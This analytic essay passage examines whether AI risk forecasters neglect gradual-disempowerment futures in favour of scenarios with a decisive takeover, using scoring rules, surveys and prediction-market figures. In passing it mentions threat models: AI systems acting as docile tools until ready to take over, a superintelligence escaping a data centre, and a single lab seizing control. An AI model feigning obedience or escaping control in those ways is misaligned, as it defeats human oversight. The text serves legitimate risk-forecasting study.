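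Yudkowsky explains why he expects so little warning by comparing AI to a nuclear reactor, which produces almost no power just below the critical point until a slight change sets off a chain reaction. He also mentions the Wright brothers, because no earlier aeroplane flew almost as well as theirs. Christiano replied that if an AI system could end the world out of nowhere, AI products worth $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere. Neither man could point to a past case that settled the matter, so a shortage of precedents is as much of a problem for people who predict a climax as for those who do not.

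For his 1997 forecasts, Tetlock also asked the same people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is a much clearer example of a possible decisive moment.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war had happened by 2022, so the specialists scored 0.01 on average and the others 0.06, where lower is better. If a war had broken out before 2007, the ranking would have reversed, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same answers for the next 50 or 100 years, so their past scores don't help anyone choose between them.

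Tetlock and colleagues suggest scoring catastrophes with a logarithmic rule, in which the penalty is −ln(*p*) if an event with forecast probability *p* happens. Suppose two people gave a disaster chances of 1% and 10%, and it happened. Their Brier scores would be fairly close, at 0.98 and 0.81, but their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 2.3. The logarithmic rule gives people a stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk, but this penalty can be applied only after the disaster happens.

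Most climaxes would be easier to recognise than a gradual loss of influence, and so easier to score afterwards, but that doesn't make them easier to predict. Forecasters can check a predicted trend against new figures every year and correct mistakes, whereas a prediction of a single decisive event gives them one result, which may come too late to use. *AI 2027* partly avoids this problem because its authors have graded the dated steps leading up to its climax, but an account of slow change can include such steps too.

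### How far ahead each part can be forecast

Some kinds of claim in an account of slow change look much more predictable than others. The ranges below are rough judgements, because nobody has tested forecasts about AI over these periods.

| Part of the account | Example | Range at which a forecast looks useful |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a trend | AI makes a growing share of company decisions | Ten years or more, while the same pressures continue |
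| Level of a measured quantity | Labour's share of US income is below 50% | Five to ten years, or longer if the quantity changes slowly |
| Order of events | Companies automate supply chains before they can do without workers | Any distance, if the later step requires the earlier one |
| Date of a threshold | The year in which most large companies let AI decide their investments | A few years |
| End state | People no longer have any real influence | No demonstrated skill beyond 25 years |

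The border forecasts are the main reason to put the limit for forecasting levels at about ten years. They concerned political outcomes with many actors, and by 25 years the forecasters had lost most of their advantage over the base rate. Some quantities, such as population, can be forecast further ahead. Whether a 25-year forecast is reliable depends on what keeps the quantity from changing quickly.

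Predicting the order of events is less useful without also predicting the time between them. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks the gap could be a month or even an hour. Both could be right about the order, but only Christiano's version would give anyone time to respond.

Theory can show what end state would follow if certain conditions held, but no forecaster has a record that would justify confidence in a probability for 2100. Someone worried about that year could forecast which measurable steps will happen by 2036, check the results, and then forecast the next ten years.

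## What the AI risk community counts as a prediction

Forecasters can predict some slow changes well enough to make scoring worthwhile, at least over five or ten years. If the AI risk community still does not treat accounts of such changes as forecasts, it may be biased. The bias would be that people judge two futures about equally likely but treat only one as a forecast because it has a decisive event.

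The charge that the AI risk community is biased against futures without a decisive moment needs evidence, both about how much attention it gives them and about whether it treats them as forecasts. A community that gave takeover a 30% chance and gradual disempowerment a 1% chance would have good reason to spend most of its time on takeover. Readers can also decline to treat a text as a forecast because it gives no dates, without being biased against its plot.

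### A survey of safety researchers

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then asked for the probability of each of five explanations and of a sixth option, "other".

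Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* explains the five scenarios in plain language. One is the classic superintelligence story, in which AI quickly becomes far more capable than people. Two come from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Alexander calls Part I "Goodharting ourselves to death", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. He compares the result to a king whose courtiers flatter him while his kingdom falls apart. The other two are a war that AI somehow causes and deliberate misuse, for example by terrorists with AI-designed weapons.

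The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%. On this measure, people who already worried about AI considered Part I, a catastrophe with no decisive moment, about as likely as the superintelligence scenario that had started their field. Since entering the field, 69% of them had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario. They may have come to doubt it, or to expect another disaster first.

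The similar medians hide a lot of disagreement. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The charge of bias depends on the scenarios being equally probable, but the medians could be similar even if few respondents thought Part I and superintelligence were equally likely.

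"Other" had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the scenarios people described under it had no public write-up. But "other" covers many different stories, each of which may be less likely than any of the five named scenarios, so its high median doesn't show that the likeliest catastrophes were ones nobody had written about. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett chose the five because earlier discussion concentrated on them, so a little-known slow catastrophe could only have appeared under "other".

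The survey assumed a catastrophe, so it provides no evidence of how likely the researchers considered a good or mixed future without a decisive moment, such as the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It also predates ChatGPT by more than two years, and nobody seems to have repeated it.

### Five worlds

Forecasters have also put probabilities on a wider range of futures, including good ones. Aaronson and Barak's *Five Worlds of AI* describes five extreme outcomes without estimating how likely they are. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI disappoints people much as nuclear power did. In Futurama, AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, but it remains a tool and does mostly good. In AI-Dystopia, similar technology leads to mass surveillance and job losses while a tiny elite grows rich. In the last two worlds, AI systems no longer need people. They look after people like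 benevolent gods in Singularia and cause human extinction in Paperclipalypse. Civilisation continues in recognisable form in the first three.

Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) asks forecasters to divide 100% among the five worlds, with an answer due in 2050. Users of Manifold, a prediction market site, can bet on the same five worlds in two markets. *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* will be settled by the site's moderators in 2150, and *Which AI future will we get?* will be settled by its creator in the same year.

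| World | Metaculus, July 2025 | Manifold, moderators decide | Manifold, creator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
| Total for the first three | 63.6% | 55% | 51% |

By October 2025, 245 forecasters had answered the Metaculus question, and the site displayed only the three leading worlds: Futurama at 29.9%, AI-Dystopia at 26.3% and Singularia at 18.3%. The other two shared the remaining 25.5%, and neither can have exceeded 18.3%, so AI-Fizzle must have had at least 7.2%. The three worlds in which civilisation recognisably continues (Futurama, AI-Dystopia and AI-Fizzle) therefore totalled between about 63% and 74.5%, the same as in July or higher.

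The two Manifold markets give Paperclipalypse probabilities of 7% and 30%, although their descriptions are nearly the same. Part of the reason may be that nobody expects to collect on a bet in 2150. The creator of one market calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use its own prices as a guide when settling it, so people who bet there are partly predicting how others will bet.

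None of these figures is the probability of a future without a climax, because Aaronson and Barak's worlds are classes of outcome and a climax is part of the path to an outcome. A general who replaces his soldiers with obedient machines and seizes power in an afternoon would bring about AI-Dystopia, in which people can no longer refuse orders. The slow automation of police forces that Kulveit's group describes could bring about the same world. Critch's production web has no climax, but it would count as Paperclipalypse because everyone dies.

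If futures without a climax account for 90% of the probability in the first three worlds and 30% in the other two, the July figures give them a total probability of about 68% (0.9 × 64% + 0.3 × 36%). If the shares were 60% and 10%, the total would be 42%. Metaculus has no question that would show which estimate is closer to the truth.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak* objected that two worlds could differ in a single decision by a single person and still end up in different categories, so the categories are less separate than their names suggest. Aaronson and Barak partly agree. They think humanity could move from one world to another, and that some people could call a future Futurama while others called it AI-Dystopia. In Paperclipalypse, the AI systems may behave like the docile tools of Futurama until they are ready to act. One reader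 said the list lacked a world like the one in Hanson's *The Age of Em*, where everything changes quickly and people disagree about whether the result is good.

Forecasters do take undramatic outcomes seriously. In each of the three columns, at least half of the probability is on worlds other than paradise or extinction, the two outcomes that someone who read only famous scenarios might think the community expects.

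### Agreement over a thousand years

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives a better idea of what happens when researchers ask about harms that are slower or less than total. It describes an eight-week exercise in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were all specialists, while nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. By the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

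Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their lives to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of the harms first happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
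| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns need not add up to 100%.)

The sceptics were therefore fairly pessimistic about AI over a span of centuries. The harms they considered included extinction, and even a distant catastrophe could happen suddenly. They also thought one harm before 2100 was more likely than the other group did, giving a 4% chance, against 2%, that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being.

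In the question closest to gradual disempowerment, participants estimated when, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force that determines the future. AI would need as much power relative to humans as humans had relative to other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants did not think this displacement would necessarily be bad. The answers show that forecasters will put a date on a loss of human influence even when it isn't tied to a decisive event. But the outcome depends on what each forecaster will think at the time, so nobody else could settle the question.

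Rosenberg and colleagues' main question counted an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct, or if the population stayed below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This excluded a rich world in which machines make every decision for billions of comfortable people, even if it was permanent. When the researchers asked the sceptics what they expected instead of catastrophe, one answer was that people and AI would gradually merge in a way that did not fit the questions' resolution criteria. This is the study's most direct evidence of neglect, because experienced forecasters took a future without a decisive moment seriously and the researchers had given them no question on which to record how likely it was.

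Still, the study also gives a good reason to ignore the predictions in a slow account. The participants considered how they would react if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said they would think an existential catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would prove that people could control powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was near. Even if Christiano or Kulveit correctly predicted the growth, these forecasters would not agree on what to learn from it.

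Accounts like Kulveit's may also suit neither group's way of thinking. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which should make them sympathetic, but they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group trusted such arguments more but mostly expected the danger before 2100. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* suggested that the groups differ over long arguments because of what each has to defend, and that temperament has little to do with it. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. Gradual disempowerment would also break with history, so its supporters need a long argument, and they have no dramatic demonstration to support it.

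### Definitions that ask for an event

Some definitions of catastrophe exclude slow ones before anyone has estimated their probability. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that are bad in total. She calls this the decisive view of AI risk and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, wear down institutions and trust until society can no longer recover from a shock. She argues that researchers often neglect this possibility.

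*Gradual Disempowerment* calls its outcome an existential catastrophe. Ord's wording, applied strictly, would exclude any outcome without a decisive moment. But the label may still be justified, because Kulveit and colleagues think the loss becomes irreversible at some point, and a strict reader could count that point as the decisive moment even if nobody notices it. Bostrom's definition, which Kasirzadeh also quotes, requires only extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential, so a researcher who wants to include slow catastrophes has a respectable definition to use.

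The division of labour between researchers may do more than the definition to keep AI futures without a decisive moment from being counted as predictions. Kasirzadeh describes how people sort AI's dangers into "existential" risks and "ethical" or "social" ones, and treat the two as separate subjects. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, he told an interviewer that his worries were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of biased AI systems, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Someone who studies how AI erodes trust in courts will probably publish for readers interested in ethical and social risks. Forecasters who collect predictions about catastrophe could miss that work without judging the outcome it describes to be unlikely.

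Kasirzadeh's example of a slow catastrophe ends suddenly. After years of damage, a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, and civilisation collapses. This is much closer to Part II of Christiano's post than to Part I. The sudden ending is odd in a paper written to defend the idea of slow catastrophe, though she may think that weakened societies fail this way. A forecaster looking for something to score would probably choose the collapse.

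People who work on AI risk often compare their "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Asking for a single number can also hide the difference between how confident someone is in an outcome and how plausible they find it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One side certainly has a star, three others might, and two do not. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, but so is 4/6 if they ask whether one could. CSET recommends methods that keep both numbers, which it calls Belief and Plausibility.

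The range of probabilities consistent with the evidence may be especially wide for claims about slow change, because nobody knows where the thresholds are. Kulveit's group claims that disempowerment "could" happen, which is closer to a statement of possibility than to the probability people want when they ask for a p(doom). A Brier score also needs a single probability. A forecaster who answers "between 1/6 and 4/6" may be more honest, but nobody can score that answer without first choosing a number within the range.

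### Dates and skin in the game

Many readers treat a date as evidence that an author is serious. Jasmine Sun writes in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, her interview with *AI 2027*'s lead author, that "putting dates on predictions requires skin in the game". She takes the dates in *AI 2027* as a sign that its authors believe their story, since people will mock them if it turns out wrong.

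Kokotajlo applies the same test. He recalls a workshop on imagining the future at which some people wrote dated timelines and others wrote about a day in a character's life in 2035, and he regards only the timelines as forecasts. He complains that *Machines of Loving Grace*, a hopeful essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has no dates. But he does not require a decisive moment. To explain how two people can compare their scenarios, he gives the example of one author who expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and another who expects AI to transform the economy gradually. He says each scenario is a falsifiable prediction if both include dates.

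This rule is fair to slow futures in principle, but it works against them in practice because an author risks little by predicting something for a distant date. An author who predicts a superhuman coder for 2027 will soon face critics, while one who predicts the end of human influence for 2070 may die before the prediction can be checked. If readers reward authors for risking embarrassment, they will favor predictions about the next few years, and the world can only be transformed that soon if events move very fast.

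The community also tends to sort futures by speed. At one of Kokotajlo's exercises, participants' scenarios went up on a wall in order from fastest to slowest. A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute offered experts a choice of slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. A critic objected that the experts could not choose "none of these", in an Effective Altruism Forum post whose title begins *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*.

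A scenario's speed is important, but its place on Kokotajlo's wall doesn't show whether one event decides its outcome. Critch's fast version of the production web, which has no decisive moment, would hang at the fast end, next to stories in which a single laboratory takes over the world. A slow story could still end with a coup in 2060.

Most of the bets that sceptics offered on *AI 2027* were also about whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism*. The team did not want to make the same bet repeatedly, so it asked for others, such as bets on what would happen after an explosion. One writer responded to *AI 2027* with an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion until the following decade. The two scenarios therefore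 differ mainly in when the explosion happens.

### What the *AI 2027* team did with alternatives

The team behind the best-known scenario with a climax held a contest for alternative scenarios, but it drew few entries. Kokotajlo told Sun that about 15 people entered and that most of the entries were very low quality.

Kokotajlo mentioned two entries that he would mark down as implausible. In one, everything is normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. In the other, the Pope gives a speech and the world adopts global government. Both depend on a single dramatic event, so he was hardly rewarding entries for having one. He named Laine's *A History of the Future*, which has no climax, as an example of the quality he wanted. He did not grade it, but he praised it for going period by period and covering politics and ordinary life as well as technology.

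A shortage of scenario writers may explain more than the judges' taste does. Kokotajlo estimates that *What 2026 looks like* took him about two months at half time, and that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work. He thinks dozens of people could have written the first as accurately, but they were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. He also thinks people avoid writing scenarios because nobody can criticise a prediction that was never written down. Both reasons apply to scenarios with or without a decisive moment. But if few people write dated scenarios, there may be almost none without a decisive moment to score, whatever readers prefer.

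The AI Futures Project also defends the single leading company in *AI 2027* as a forecast, not a storytelling device. Max Harms, a critic who liked much of the scenario, wanted it to show several competitors racing each other instead. The team answered that most industries have a technological leader, and that an intelligence explosion would turn a lead of a few months into a large gap in ability. One company could decide the outcome if the explosion is as fast as the team expects, so a reader who doubts that speed has reason to doubt the single company too.

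In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which describes a future with several powerful AI systems. Such a story can still have a climax if one of them wins. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the team was mostly working on its next big scenario. This doesn't prove that the team treats all futures alike, but a group biased against rivals to its own story would have little reason to run a contest for them.

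### Which danger comes first

Someone can believe in gradual disempowerment and still have a good reason to spend more time on sudden takeover. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls disempowerment the baseline in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In what he calls Phase 1, people must prevent catastrophic misuse and make AI systems do what their users want. If they succeed, Phase 2 begins, and they must stay in control of a world full of AI systems that outcompete them. He expects them to fail by default, but only "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first".

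His condition makes a large difference to the probability. Suppose that gradual disempowerment would take 30 years and would certainly happen if nothing interrupted it, and that each year brings a 2% chance of a sudden catastrophe. The chance that the slow process reaches its end is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

A person could therefore be certain that disempowerment is the default and still give it little more than an even chance. If the annual chance of a sudden catastrophe is 5%, the chance of disempowerment falls to about 21%. This is one reason people convinced by Kulveit's argument might not forecast the outcome. Alexander had expected a similar effect in the 2020 survey. He was surprised that war and misuse did not score higher than superintelligence, since people could cause a disaster with AI before the stranger possibilities developed.

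The order of events also affects which danger to work on first. If two dangers are equally likely, and one could strike by 2030 and the other by 2060, it makes sense to start with the first, because researchers could delay work on the second for five years and still have time. But this argument depends on the last date at which action would help. If that date comes long before the harm, as it may, a slow danger can be just as urgent as a sudden one. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who put human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or psychological dependence, only one to five years away. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and adds that the point of no return may already have passed.

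Davidad's estimate is a dated forecast of a future that may have no decisive moment, and the date alone does little to make it checkable. If people still seem to be in charge after the five years, he could say that they lost control without noticing, and nobody has written a test that would show whether they had.

Aaronson and Barak draw almost the opposite lesson about priorities. They think only the most drastic regulation could prevent a Paperclipalypse, while ordinary laws could make the difference between Futurama and AI-Dystopia. They therefore suggest that it may be worth concentrating on the less extreme worlds, however likely extinction is. This advice is compatible with the argument from urgency, which is about how soon people need to act rather than where their effort would help.

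Urgency could justify spending more research money on takeover. It is a weaker reason for not scoring slow accounts, because a first grading takes an evening and can begin with claims whose dates have already passed. Mowshowitz's experience also suggests that some readers reject slow accounts for reasons other than urgency. He writes that he had made similar arguments for some time "with little success", and he hoped a formal paper would make people take them seriously. In his view, the economist Tyler Cowen then responded as if the paper were about AI systems conspiring together, which its argument does not require. If he has read Cowen correctly, even a sympathetic and well-informed reader can mistake a slow account for a takeover story before evaluating it.

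### What each explanation predicts

*What failure looks like* would go unscored whether the reason is missing dates, bias or unpredictability, so it can't help us choose between these explanations. Accounts that have dates but no decisive moment could, because the three explanations imply different treatment for them.

| Explanation | What should happen to dated accounts without a climax | What would count against the explanation |
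|---|---|---|
| Authors leave out dates and probabilities | Reviewers grade them about as often as equally famous accounts with a climax | Reviewers continue to ignore them |
| People are biased towards decisive events | Reviewers ignore them even when forecasters think them equally likely | Reviewers grade both kinds equally often |
| Nobody can forecast such futures | Reviewers grade them, and they do no better than a simple rule such as "current trends continue" | They beat the simple rule on several claims that were hard to predict |

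More than one of these explanations could be true. If bias keeps people from scoring slow accounts, nobody can find out how accurate those accounts are, or whether slow change is unpredictable. Tetlock's results on borders and nuclear weapons help only partly, because those changes happen on particular days.

So far, reviewers have graded *What 2026 looks like*, as the first explanation predicts, and have apparently not graded Laine's story, as the second predicts. One ungraded story proves very little. If outside reviewers graded half of all dated scenarios within two years, whatever their plot, three independent scenarios would all go ungraded by chance one time in eight, and six would do so one time in 64. The sample could also include the Foresight Institute's two scenarios and the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, but all three disclaim prediction, which gives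 reviewers a separate reason not to grade them.

A fair test would also have to control for how well known a scenario's authors are. Researchers could do this by showing forecasters two versions of one scenario, only one of which has a decisive event, and asking how likely each version is and which is worth grading. If forecasters preferred to grade the version with the decisive event even though they thought both equally likely, bias would be the best explanation. If they had no preference, the real-world difference would have more to do with well-known authors and publicity.

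Jan Kulveit, lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, has a bet with the AI Futures Project that *AI 2027* will turn out less accurate than *What 2026 looks like*. He pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right, so he can expect to profit only if he is more than about 89% sure. He has not published a comparable probability for his own account of the future. In April 2028, judges from a list that includes Mowshowitz, Tetlock and the three best AI systems at the time will score both stories by the same standard, although only *AI 2027* has a climax.
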